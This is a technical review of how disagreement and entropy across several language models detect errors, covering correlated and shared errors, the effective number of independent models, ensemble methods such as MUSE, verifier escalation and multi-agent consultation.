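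Yu and colleagues tested models on 400 science questions from ScienceQA and 200 harder questions from MMMU-Pro. They drew ten samples per question from eight small models (1 to 4 billion parameters), six large open models (27 to 35 billion) and six commercial models. The commercial models included Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, all current in mid-2026. The researchers evaluated every possible group of three models within each class.

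Pooled entropy detected wrong group answers with a mean AUROC of 0.764 for small models and 0.906 for large ones. In both classes, it did better than the entropy of the models' votes and than relying on the model with the lowest entropy. For commercial models, the conflict term scored highest, with an AUROC of 0.819, followed by the entropy of the votes at 0.798 and pooled entropy at 0.793.

The conflict term's lead among commercial models is only weak evidence that it suits stronger models. The 20 groups all come from the same six models, so they are far from independent. Two of the six ran at default temperatures, which makes their entropies hard to compare with the others', though the conflict term may have been less affected because it subtracts the mean entropy. The commercial models also averaged only 71% accuracy, surprisingly below the large open models' 88%, and some of the counted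 errors may have come from settings or from how the software read the answers.

When Yu and colleagues enlarged the groups of small models from two to eight, the AUROC of pooled entropy rose from 0.757 to 0.840, while that of the conflict term fell from 0.709 to 0.588. They explain the fall by noting that the conflict term measures conflict, not error. But this is true for groups of any size, so it does not explain why the term gets worse as groups grow.

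A more likely reason is that conflict threatens the group's answer less in a large group. When two models are each certain of a different answer, neither answer has a majority, and the group is right at most half of the time. When eight models are certain and one disagrees with the rest, the conflict term is still 0.377 nats, but the other seven determine the answer, which is often right. If each of the eight models instead gives the same two years equal probability, the conflict term is zero, although the group has at most an even chance of being right. The conflict term is therefore higher for the case that is often right, whereas pooled entropy is higher for the even split, at 0.693 nats compared with 0.377.

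*Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons* (2026) derives a related result for a simplified mathematical model of classifiers. Adding members to an ensemble makes it easier to identify the cases on which they tend to disagree widely, but their disagreement then provides less information about errors beyond what the average prediction already gives. In the paper's simulations, when reviewers could check only a fixed number of cases, ranking them by disagreement alone caught fewer errors than ranking them by entropy. The mathematical model has two classes and normally distributed noise, so the result may not carry over directly to language models.

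### Detecting conflict itself

Yu and colleagues also tested how well the scores detect conflict. They counted a question as a conflict if any two models' most common answers differed.

| Models | AUROC of pooled entropy for conflicts | AUROC of the conflict term for conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.872 | 0.916 |
| Large | 0.962 | 0.982 |
| Commercial | 0.879 | 0.874 |

These figures are much higher than those for errors, but the task is easier because the label and the scores come from the same answer distributions. Comparing the models' most common answers would give an AUROC of 1, because that comparison defines the label. The test therefore checks whether the conflict term behaves as intended. The term's AUROC is below 1 partly because models can have the same most common answer but differ a lot in how often they give it.

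The scores were much weaker predictors of errors in a multi-step system. A language model answered 100 ScienceQA questions about images it could not see. Over three rounds, it sent instructions to three small vision-language models, which reported what they saw. Yu and colleagues measured the uncertainty of these reports in each round and tested whether it predicted errors in the final answer.

The system got 37 of the 100 questions wrong. Using the highest value from the three rounds, pooled entropy had an AUROC of 0.619, the conflict term 0.599 and the entropy of the models' votes 0.606. With so few questions, the standard error is about 0.06, so these differences are too small to show which score is best. Pooled entropy's AUROC is about two standard errors above chance.

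Such a system can be wrong even when the models agree about the image. For example, all three models may correctly report that a diagram contains two magnets, but the language model may still draw the wrong conclusion about whether they attract each other. The scores also became less informative with each round. When Yu and colleagues asked for a provisional answer after each round, the AUROC of pooled entropy fell from 0.634 after the first to 0.598 after the second and 0.551 after the third. They suggest that the later, more specific instructions settled what was visible in the image, so the remaining errors came mostly from reasoning or from mistakes the models shared.

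### When a conflict means that a particular model is wrong

A method that perfectly detects disagreement between models can still be mediocre at detecting errors. Suppose models A and B each give one answer to each of the same 1,000 questions, and every question has one correct answer. A gets 800 right. The table compares the results if B also gets 800 right with the results if B gets only 500 right.

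| | B right on 800 | B right on 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 700 | 450 |
| Only A right | 100 | 350 |
| Only B right | 100 | 50 |
| Both wrong, with different answers | 40 | 90 |
| Both wrong, with the same answer | 60 | 60 |
| Conflicts | 240 | 490 |
| Share of conflicts on which A is wrong | 58% | 29% |
| AUROC of conflict for A's errors | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| AUROC of conflict for B's errors | 0.79 | 0.89 |

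The AUROCs follow from a simple formula. A score that can only be "conflict" or "no conflict" has an AUROC of

½ × (1 + share of wrong answers with a conflict − share of right answers with a conflict)

With the more accurate B, 140 of A's 200 wrong answers (70%) and 100 of its 800 right ones (12.5%) cause a conflict, which gives 0.79. With the less accurate B, A's wrong answers still cause a conflict 70% of the time, but its right ones do so 44% of the time, so in most of the conflicts A is right and B is wrong.

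The same 490 conflicts signal B's errors much more reliably than A's. This is consistent with the low AUROCs for Llama on GSM8K and Qwen on summaries, where the tested model was the best in its group. It also helps explain why checking whether two answers match worked so well when a much stronger model was compared with a weak one. An AUROC for disagreement is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the accuracy of both models.

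Whether entropy or disagreement detects errors better also depends on what counts as an error. *Wrong Together* (2026) had several language models simulate people's answers to surveys and tested which scores could identify inaccurate estimates. For comparisons between estimates, disagreement between the models had an AUROC of 0.87, while the entropy of the group's combined answers had 0.65, the reverse of the pattern in Yu and colleagues' larger groups of small models. High entropy is not a sign of error on a survey question, because people hold different opinions and a model that gives varied answers may be accurate, whereas varied answers to a question about a year mean that some of them are wrong.

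Disagreement was less useful for detecting errors in the absolute level of each estimate, with an AUROC of 0.71. A possible reason is that roughly 38% of the variance in the errors came from errors that all the models shared and that were the same for every country. These errors cancel when we compare two countries, but they remain in each country's estimate and cause no disagreement between models.

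In the example, the 60 questions on which A and B give the same wrong answer are a simple case of this problem. A better divergence measure or more samples would not find these errors, because the two models agree. B can therefore expose at most 70% of A's errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) shows that choosing a second model from a different family does little to make such errors rarer.

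## When models agree on the same wrong answer

Suppose models A and B each give 1942 in 95% of their samples and 1941 in the other 5%. Their answer distributions are identical, so the conflict term and every divergence between them are zero. By the relabelling argument, swapping the two answers in both models would leave these scores and the pooled entropy unchanged.

Divergence can also miss a shared error when the models' confidence differs. If A answers 1942 in 95% of its samples and B does so in 80%, their total variation distance is 0.15. The distance would be the same if both favoured the correct answer, 1941, with those confidences. How well disagreement detects errors therefore depends on how often models make the same mistake.

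### How error rates and correlation determine the overlap

Gorbett and colleagues study the simplest case, in which two models each accept or reject the same claims. For a false claim, let E₁ be 1 if the first model accepts it and 0 otherwise, and define E₂ the same way for the second model. The averages of E₁ and E₂ over all false claims are the models' error rates, p₁ and p₂. The product E₁E₂ is 1 only when both models accept the claim, so its average is the shared error rate, the share of false claims that both models accept.

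The correlation ρ between the models' errors is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. The covariance is the average of E₁E₂ minus p₁p₂. A quantity that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). Rearranging gives

shared error rate = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap we would expect from independent errors, and the second is the effect of correlation.

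If the weaker model accepts 10% of false claims, the better model accepts 5%, and they err independently, their errors overlap on 0.5% of false claims. The weaker model therefore disagrees with the better one on nine out of ten of the better model's errors. If the weaker model instead accepts every false claim that the better one accepts, the overlap is 5% and disagreement reveals none of the better model's errors. The table shows cases in between.

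| Correlation between errors | False claims that both accept | Better model's errors exposed by disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 77% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 3.8% | 25% |
| 0.69 | 5.0% | 0% |

With these error rates, the correlation cannot exceed 0.69, because the weaker model must make some errors that the stronger one does not. A correlation that seems modest can therefore mean that comparing the models' answers misses a large share of the errors.

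Gorbett and colleagues measured the overlap for 15 open-weight models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters on five datasets, including common misconceptions and simple factual statements. They read each model's verdict both from the probability it assigned to "Yes" when asked whether a claim was true and from probes trained on its internal activations. One type of probe uses the difference between the average activations for true and false claims, and the other is a logistic regression.

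For a fair comparison, they adjusted the text verdicts so that each model accepted as many claims as its probe did. On average, two models' text verdicts then both accepted 13.3% of false claims, while two mean-difference probes both accepted 9.1%. The probes did better because they were more accurate. Their errors were no more independent, with a correlation of 0.28 compared with 0.25 for the text verdicts. In an average pair of probes, disagreement exposed only about 40% of the more accurate probe's errors.

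### Finding some shared errors without an answer key

Measuring the shared error rate normally requires knowing which claims are false, but Gorbett and colleagues also derive a lower bound that can be computed without knowing this. They ask both models about a claim and its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". Exactly one of the two is true, so if both models accept both claims, they are both wrong about the false one.

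Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of those ten, both also accept the true claim. We can count these six without an answer key, so we know the shared error rate is at least 6%, although it is actually 10%. In the other four pairs, at least one model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. If both do, their answers look exactly like those of two models that are right.

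The method therefore works best on models that contradict themselves. Depending on the dataset, the bound covered 71% to 98% of the shared errors in the models' text verdicts before the adjustment for how often the models said yes, and 30% to 78% after it. If a model is trained to answer opposite claims consistently, the bound can be close to zero even when that model shares many errors with another.

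The remaining errors can still matter. After the adjustment, 8% to 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false on three of the datasets, but the bound could establish only 2% to 11%.

Some of the remaining errors can be detected from the models' activations. Gorbett and colleagues ranked claims that both models accepted by the output of logistic probes trained on other claims from the same dataset. This ranking separated false claims from true ones with an AUROC of about 0.90. A separate detector trained on shared errors reached 0.82, but only 0.64 on datasets not used in its training. Comparing models adds little here because the useful signal is each model's own uncertainty, and using both models' activations worked no better than using those of the better single model.

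### How often two wrong models give the same answer

When a question has more than two possible answers, the shared error rate is the fraction of questions both models get wrong, multiplied by the fraction of those on which their wrong answers match. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, the two equally accurate models were both wrong on 100 and gave the same answer on 60% of those, so their shared error rate was 6%.

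The 60% is realistic. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed the answers of 71 models to four-option questions from HELM, a public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Even models with nothing in common should agree somewhat more often than chance, since some wrong options are more tempting than others.

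More accurate models gave the same wrong answer more often. On HELM, when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, their wrong answers matched about 13 percentage points more often, while coming from the same company added only two points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the same rise in accuracy added five points, a shared company nearly seven, and a shared architecture nearly eight. Each estimate comes from a regression that holds the other listed factors constant.

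Measuring similarity by overall agreement would exaggerate the trend, because accurate models agree on many right answers. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, point out that KL and Jensen-Shannon divergence have this problem too. A low average divergence between two models can simply mean that both are usually right. Their own measure subtracts the agreement we would expect from independent models of the same accuracy:

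similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models are always certain and each answers 90% of four-option questions correctly. If they are independent, they are both right on 81% of questions and choose the same wrong option on another 0.3%, so their expected agreement is 81.3%. If they agree on 87%, their similarity is 0.30. Two models with 50% accuracy have an expected agreement of 33.3%, so they need to agree on only 53% to reach the same similarity.

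Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Models in the more accurate groups were more similar to each other. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, since models were only slightly more similar on difficult questions.

Shared errors can become less common as models improve, even if the models' wrong answers match more often. Suppose two models are both wrong on the same 20% of questions and their wrong answers match half of the time, so they share errors on 10% of all questions. If their successors are both wrong on 8% and match 70% of the time, the shared error rate falls to 5.6%. However, disagreement then reveals only 30% of the questions that both models get wrong, down from 50%.

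### Law and forecasting

Newer models also share many errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, on 305 four-option questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Two models picking at random among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. If the 87% is the average share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, the chance baseline is higher, because a question that only one model gets wrong counts as 100% agreement.

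The models had an average accuracy of 75%. If 15 models with that accuracy made errors independently, a majority vote would be right on about 98% of the questions. The actual vote was right on only 84.3%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. The best single model did better than the vote, at 90.5%. A few questions were ambiguous or relied on documents the models had not received, but too few to explain the gap.

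Models' errors seem to overlap even more in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all several generations old, for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions about events whose outcomes were already known. A forecast's error was its probability minus the outcome, with yes counting as 1 and no as 0. The errors of each pair of models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Excluding questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training hardly changed the result.

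The 0.77 correlation overstates how much the models have in common, because both errors are measured against the same outcome. Suppose half of the questions resolve to yes, and two forecasters give unrelated probabilities with a standard deviation of 0.2. The outcome has a variance of 0.25 and each set of forecasts a variance of 0.04, so the errors have a correlation of 0.25/(0.25 + 0.04) = 0.86. The comparison with people is fair only if researchers calculated the human correlations the same way. All three models also gave too high a probability of yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared mistake. Averaging their forecasts would not remove this bias.

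### The effective number of models

We can express correlation as a loss of models. Suppose the errors of k models all have the same variance σ², and each pair has a correlation of φ. The variance of their average error is

σ² [1 + (k − 1)φ] / k

The average error of n independent models has a variance of σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent models:

n = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

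The value of n equals k when φ is 0 and falls to 1 when φ is 1, however many models there are. For values of φ in between, n approaches 1/φ as the group grows, so a correlation of 0.4 limits even a very large group to the equivalent of 2.5 independent models.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula, which the statistician Leslie Kish introduced for surveys, to nine models from seven families. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had a mean correlation of 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent ones. The first five models alone were equivalent to 1.96. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more correlated and reduced the effective number to 1.94.

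All nine models gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and 29 of these answers (9.1%) were wrong. If their errors had been independent, only about 0.02% of unanimous answers would have been wrong. All nine were also wrong on another 22 pairs but gave different answers, so a divergence measure could have flagged those pairs. Agreement was still informative, since the majority answer was right on only 63% of the pairs where the models disagreed.

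Some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings of unclear sentences, because Kohli took the majority label of 100 people as the right answer, and those people often disagreed. But the effective number was still only 2.67 on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the people chose the same label.

The formula fits numerical estimates better than votes, because people usually average estimates. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models in Fermi Estimation*, tested 15 open-weight models on 529 questions that require a rough calculation, such as how much coffee people drank at a conference. They measured errors in powers of ten. Two answers from the same model had an error correlation of 0.906, so 30 answers were equivalent to only 1.10 independent ones. Answers from different models had a correlation of 0.591, and at that correlation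 30 answers are equivalent to 1.65 independent ones.

One reason is that every model overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, which pulled the estimates towards roughly a million. But this tendency explained only about 17% of the variation in a model's average error from question to question, and the models' errors remained strongly correlated after the researchers removed its effect. The models had at most 72 billion parameters and ran without extended reasoning, so stronger systems may do better.

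### When every model fails

The effective number describes a group's average error, but it does not determine how often all the models fail together. Suppose three models are each wrong on half the questions, and each pair is wrong together on a quarter, so their errors are uncorrelated. The table shows two ways this can happen, with each row covering a quarter of the questions.

| Models that are wrong in the first case | Models that are wrong in the second case |
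|---|---|
| all three | none |
| only the first | the first and second |
| only the second | the first and third |
| only the third | the second and third |

All three models fail together on 25% of the questions in the first case and on none in the second, although their error rates and pairwise correlations are the same in both cases.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves this for any group of three or more models. The result matters because a system that can only choose among the models' answers cannot have accuracy above 1 minus the share of questions that every model gets wrong. Chen measured this share for 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. On MATH-500, all 67 failed on 17 of 330 problems (5.2%). A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted only 2.1%.

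The 5.2% may be too high, because strict grading or errors in the answer key could have made right answers count as wrong for every model. The best of the 67 models solved 83.6% of the problems, which is surprisingly low for models of this generation. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 76% in the tests by Li and colleagues, not far below that.

The format of the questions also greatly affected how often all the models failed together. When 79 science questions from GPQA Diamond had answer options, at least one model got each question right. Without the options, all the models failed on the same ten (12.7%). With four options and dozens of models, at least one model will often pick the right answer by chance, so multiple-choice tests can make joint failure look rarer than it would be in ordinary use.

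Chen's figures count all joint failures, including those in which the models give different wrong answers. Cases in which all the models give the same wrong answer and every divergence is zero must be rarer.

### Whether different families help

A natural way to reduce shared errors is to choose models from different families (series of related models, such as Llama or Qwen). Three of the studies compare error correlations between models in the same family with those between models in different families.

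| Study | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Gorbett and colleagues, mean-difference probes | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, logistic probes | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Chen, mixed benchmarks | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, MMLU-Pro | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Kohli | 0.44 | 0.39 |

Pairs of models from different families have less correlated errors in every row, but the differences are modest. Kohli's comparison includes only two same-family pairs, and its three most correlated pairs each combine models from different families. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro have the highest correlation (0.60). Fortuna and Bertalanič found no clear effect of family.

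The effect on shared errors is smaller still. With mean-difference probes, Gorbett and colleagues found that pairs of models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for pairs from different families. With logistic probes, the shared error rate was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%), partly because two of the five families contained only one model each, and these models were less accurate than average. Without those two models, the mean-difference rates were still 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them, while the logistic rate was 8.4% for both. These results come from activations, so they may not hold exactly for text answers.

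The formula for shared errors shows why a lower correlation helps so little. If two models each accept 15% of false claims, lowering their correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the shared error rate from 6.8% to 5.6%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but replacing one model with another that accepts only 10% of false claims reduces the rate slightly more, to 5.4%. A more accurate model from the same family can therefore be a better choice than a less accurate one from another family. Shared error rates for individual pairs in the study ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of models matters a great deal, but family is a poor basis for choosing them.

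Several findings that seem to favour diversity compare using a different model with reusing the same one. This is a larger change than switching model families. Chen compared votes among three answers from the best model with votes among three models of similar accuracy. The correlation between errors was 0.80 for the repeated answers and 0.42 for the different models, and the different models' vote was 2.7 percentage points more accurate on average. On MATH-500, the gain was 2.0 points, which could be due to chance. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), two sessions of one model reviewing the same material shared 52% to 62% of their findings, while sessions of different models shared 37% to 46%. A second model is likely to find some errors that a second run of the first would miss, even if both models come from the same family.

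The evidence that a model's provider makes no difference is also weak. Manrique and colleagues grouped 15 models by how often they chose the same answer and found that the models grouped by accuracy rather than provider. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, was closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. But their measure counts shared correct answers, so accurate models would be grouped together even if their errors had nothing in common.

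Models from different companies can also be closely related. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

The way models write may predict whether they share wrong answers better than their names do. For *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts. They measured how much more a file-compression program could shrink two models' responses when it compressed them together instead of separately, then removed the part explained by length and by which characters the responses contained. Pairs of models whose responses shared less structure chose the same wrong answer less often on all ten sets of benchmark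 questions, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy and similarity of meaning.

The relationship was modest, with an average correlation of −0.22. Groups of five models chosen by this measure gave about 10% fewer wrong answers under majority vote than equally capable groups. They gave only slightly more right answers, so some questions went from a wrong majority to no majority. The reduction in wrong answers is similar, in relative terms, to the drop from 9.8% to 8.9% that Gorbett and colleagues consider negligible.

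Changing the task can also make errors less alike. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) tested language models that translate descriptions of programming tasks into formal specifications. On one benchmark, two wrong specifications had the same meaning in 25.2% of cases when the models wrote both in the same formal language, and in 21.9% when they used two different languages. On another benchmark, the share fell from 10.1% to 5.7%. This approach requires a reliable way to check whether specifications in different languages mean the same thing.

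## What a system can do once it has measured disagreement

Divergence shows that models disagree but not which of them is right, so a system needs more information to choose an answer. What information it needs depends on whether the models are uncertain or confidently contradict each other.

### Matching the response to the kind of uncertainty

When mean entropy is high and the conflict term is low, the models are uncertain in similar ways. If the question is ambiguous, the system can ask the user what they meant. If the question is clear, more samples show which answer each model gives most often, but this helps only when that answer is right. When mean entropy is low and the conflict term is high, the models confidently disagree, and more samples add almost nothing. The system then has to consult a source, a stronger model or a person, or decline to answer.

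Lin and colleagues recommend asking for clarification when a question is ambiguous, and retrieving information or deferring when knowledge is missing. The entropy term alone cannot distinguish these cases, but a system can remove the ambiguity and sample again. If entropy stays high after "When did the war begin?" becomes "When did the United States enter the Second World War?", the models probably lack the fact.

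Asking a person is worthwhile when the system's expected loss exceeds the person's expected loss plus the cost of asking. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, A and B each answered 800 correctly and conflicted on 240. A was wrong on 58% of the conflicts but on only 8% of the other questions. Suppose an error costs 1, a person errs 5% of the time, and asking costs 0.2. The expected loss from asking is then 0.25, so the system should ask about the conflicts and otherwise give A's answer. This cuts the errors from 200 to 72, including 60 that A and B share. If B had answered only 500 questions correctly, with 490 conflicts, A would be wrong on 29% of them, and asking would barely be worth the cost.

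Timing also matters for systems that take actions. Lin and colleagues point out that two situations can carry the same risk of failure but call for different responses, because asking the user a question may prevent failure in one when it is already too late in the other. For example, it is useful to detect a disagreement over a delivery date before the system places the order.

### Why low entropy is a poor basis for weighting models

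Many systems resolve a conflict automatically by giving more weight to models with low entropy, as the coordination procedure for Collaborative Entropy does. Suppose the correct answer is 1941. Two models each give 1941 in 80% of their samples and 1942 in 20%, while a third gives 1942 in 95%. Pooling the three with equal weights gives 1941 a probability of 55%, so the system picks the correct answer.

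If each model's weight is 1 minus its entropy in nats, the first two models, with an entropy of 0.500, each get a weight of 0.500, and B, with an entropy of 0.199, gets 0.801. After the weights are rescaled to sum to 1, the pool gives 1941 only 47%, so B's wrong answer, 1942, has the higher probability. Measuring entropy in bits instead raises the probability of 1942 to 62%.

Low entropy is a good reason to trust a model only if the model is usually right when its entropy is low. When the models' errors are independent, Lin and colleagues' rule for combining votes multiplies the odds from each vote. If the first two models are each right 80% of the time, each vote gives odds of 4 to 1 for 1941, and together they give 16 to 1. If B is right on 95% of the questions on which it is this consistent, its vote gives 19 to 1 for 1942, which wins narrowly with a probability of 54%. If B is right on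 only 80% of them, its vote gives 4 to 1, and 1941 wins with a probability of 80%.

B's entropy is the same in both cases. To set B's weight, we need to measure how accurate B is when its answers are that consistent. Ding's audit showed that accuracy can be far below consistency.

### MUSE

Another approach leaves some predictions out. Kruse, Afshar and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Yet Effective*, use Jensen-Shannon divergence to choose which predictions to combine on each question. Their method, MUSE, works on yes-or-no questions:

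1. Ask each model the question ten times. Resample the answers repeatedly to get many estimates of the model's probability of "yes".
2. Sort the estimates by confidence, which is their distance from 50%, and start the subset with the most confident one.
3. Add the next most confident estimate, and calculate the average divergence between the subset's members and their mean.
4. Once the subset has reached a minimum size, stop when an addition would raise this average by more than a set tolerance, and leave that addition out.
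5. Average the estimates in the subset, either equally or with weights of 1 minus entropy.

This is the greedy version. A conservative version adds the mean entropy to the divergence and stops when another estimate no longer reduces the total enough.

Because the subset starts with the most confident estimate, a confidently wrong model can keep the others out of it. Suppose three models are asked whether the United States entered the war in 1941. B gives "yes" a probability of 5%, and the other two give it 80%. The subset starts with B, and adding either of the others would raise the average divergence from zero to 0.092, above the tolerance of 0.04 that Kruse and colleagues use. With a minimum size of two, MUSE would stop there and return B's wrong answer, although a plain average of all three models would give the right one. The main experiments use a minimum of 20 estimates from a pool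 of four models, so the subset must include several from the same model, and a very confident model can supply many of them.

Kruse and colleagues tested MUSE with three 7-billion-parameter models and a 32-billion-parameter model called DS-Qwen. On TruthfulQA, the models had to judge whether answers to questions about common misconceptions were true. DS-Qwen's sampled answers were the most accurate, but MUSE's conservative version selected its estimates least often (8%) and those of the much weaker Gemma most often (64%). Kruse and colleagues interpret such patterns as adaptation to each question, but a preference for overconfident models would also explain them.

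The other tests used hospital records. The table compares greedy MUSE with a plain average of the models' probabilities. AUROC here measures how well the probability of "yes" separates patients for whom the answer is yes from the rest. Calibration error is in percentage points.

| Prediction | AUROC, plain average | AUROC, MUSE | Calibration error, plain average | Calibration error, MUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
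| Stay of at least 3 days | 0.539 | 0.615 | 7.0 | 12.4 |
| Stay of at least 7 days | 0.584 | 0.605 | 3.3 | 35.0 |
| Death in hospital | 0.595 | 0.596 | 2.3 | 2.4 |

MUSE ranked patients better than the plain average did, clearly on the first task, but its calibration was worse on all three tasks. Kruse and colleagues nevertheless conclude that MUSE improves calibration. On TruthfulQA, they compare its calibration error of 38 points with an error of 57 points for probabilities computed from DS-Qwen's tokens, but DS-Qwen's sampled answers had an error of only 19 points. MUSE's best results on TruthfulQA also came after they had restricted the pool to two models. With all four models, its AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.59.

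In the main results for TruthfulQA and the three hospital tasks, weighting the subset by 1 minus entropy increased the calibration error in ten of twelve comparisons. Selection also cannot make up for a pool of poor models. When all four models were close to chance at predicting high cholesterol, MUSE's AUROC was 0.33, lower than any single model's.

### Choosing an answer when there is no majority

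Agrawal and colleagues use the models' confidence only to break ties. If no answer has a clear majority, each model scores every answer by the average log-probability it assigns per token. The answer with the highest average score across the models wins. Three models scoring three answers takes nine passes, which are much faster than generating new answers because a model can process all the tokens of an existing text at once.

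The method assumes that the most confident model is probably the one that learned the relevant fact. If A answers 1941 and B answers 1942, each in one token with 95% confidence, both answers score −1.52 and the tie remains. If B's confidence rises to 99.9%, the score for 1941 falls to −3.48 and the score for 1942 rises slightly to −1.50. The rule then chooses B's answer because B gives A's answer almost no probability, so this rule too can favour a confidently wrong model.

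Even so, it beat random tie-breaking in most tests. With one answer from each of three small models, accuracy on a set of science questions rose from 83.9% to 89.0%, while a perfect choice would have reached 94.6%. On the six MMLU subjects, Agrawal and colleagues report a gain of 3.4 points, but their scores for the individual subjects give an average gain of 2.0. A perfect choice would have gained almost 18 points, so the method fails to recover most of the right answers that voting discards.

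Agrawal and colleagues skip the scoring when a majority exists because they consider it very unlikely that all the models will give the same wrong answer, but the evidence on shared errors contradicts that assumption.

### When to consult a second model

Sampling a second model on every question can take a lot of compute, so Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Verify when Uncertain*, do it only when the first model's consistency is intermediate. Their system draws ten answers from the first model and calculates their inconsistency, which is 1 minus the average degree to which one answer implies another. It accepts the answer if the inconsistency is below a lower threshold and rejects it if the inconsistency is above an upper one. If the inconsistency is between the two thresholds, the system draws ten answers from a second model, the verifier, and accepts or rejects the answer based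 on how well the two sets match.

A verifier with ten times as many parameters as the first model takes about ten times as much compute to sample. If the system samples the verifier on a fraction p of the questions, the added compute is about 10p times what the first model uses on all of them. Using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the verifier on every question raised the AUROC by 0.07 to 0.10 on three sets of factual questions. The two-stage rule kept 95% of that gain while using the verifier on 72% to 87% of the questions, which saved 13% to 28% of the verifier's compute.

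The rule accepts the most consistent answers without a check, although Hamidieh and colleagues found disagreement most informative for those answers. If B gives 1942 in all ten samples, its inconsistency is essentially zero, so the system never consults A. Keeping 95% of the benefit also reduces consultations only modestly, which suggests that the benefit is not confined to inconsistent answers.

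However, Xue and colleagues have a sound reason to concentrate on hesitant answers, because the same number of checks finds more errors there. The counts in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* illustrate the trade-off.

| Consistency of the answer | Answers to check | Errors among them | Checks per error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | 2,378 | about 809 | 3 |
| At least 0.8 | 20,792 | 1,213 | 17 |

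Checking only the inconsistent answers leaves 60% of the errors unchecked. Checking the consistent ones takes almost nine times as many checks, and a second model will miss the errors it shares with the first. If the second model exposes half of the errors in the answers it checks, and we ignore false alarms, checking a consistent answer is worthwhile when catching an error is worth more than about 34 checks. For an inconsistent answer, the threshold is about 6 checks. Checking consistent answers is therefore easily justified for drug doses but may not be for a pub quiz.

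A system can compare one answer from each model first and draw more samples only where the answers differ, instead of drawing ten samples from each model for every question. At Chejarla's prices, one answer from each of two models cost a fifth as much as ten answers from one. This first comparison catches many confident conflicts, although an uncertain model's single answer may not be the one it usually gives.

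### Measuring before the models see each other's answers

Some systems respond to disagreement by having the models discuss it. If three models, each certain of its answer, split two to one and the model in the minority then switches to the majority's answer, the conflict term falls to zero whether or not that answer is correct.

Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal*, measured this effect on medical exam questions in English and Vietnamese. Three copies of a model, each playing a different specialist, answered independently. Another call to the model summarised their analyses in a short report, which each specialist read before voting again. The researchers tested three open-weight models and used the votes from before and after the consultation to detect errors in the same final answers.

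The AUROC of agreement fell from 0.62–0.69 before the consultation to 0.54–0.57 after it. For Qwen3-32B on the English questions, the share of unanimous votes rose from 81% to 97%, but the share of questions on which all three specialists were wrong together also rose, from 8% to 15%. Unanimous final votes were less accurate when the specialists had initially disagreed. Across the three models, the final answer was right on 81% to 94% of the English questions when the specialists had agreed from the start, and on 58% to 63% when they had first split two to one.

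Ideally, a dissenter would switch to the majority's answer only when its own is wrong. In the study, dissenters with the right answer switched to the majority's wrong one 59% to 72% of the time, and dissenters with a wrong answer switched only slightly more often. Nguyen and colleagues simulated the second vote with different rules for switching. When only wrong dissenters switched, the AUROC stayed between 0.61 and 0.68, although the votes became just as unanimous. When right and wrong dissenters switched at the same rate, it fell to about 0.55. The loss therefore comes from dissenters switching regardless of who is right, and it also occurred in a group of three different models.

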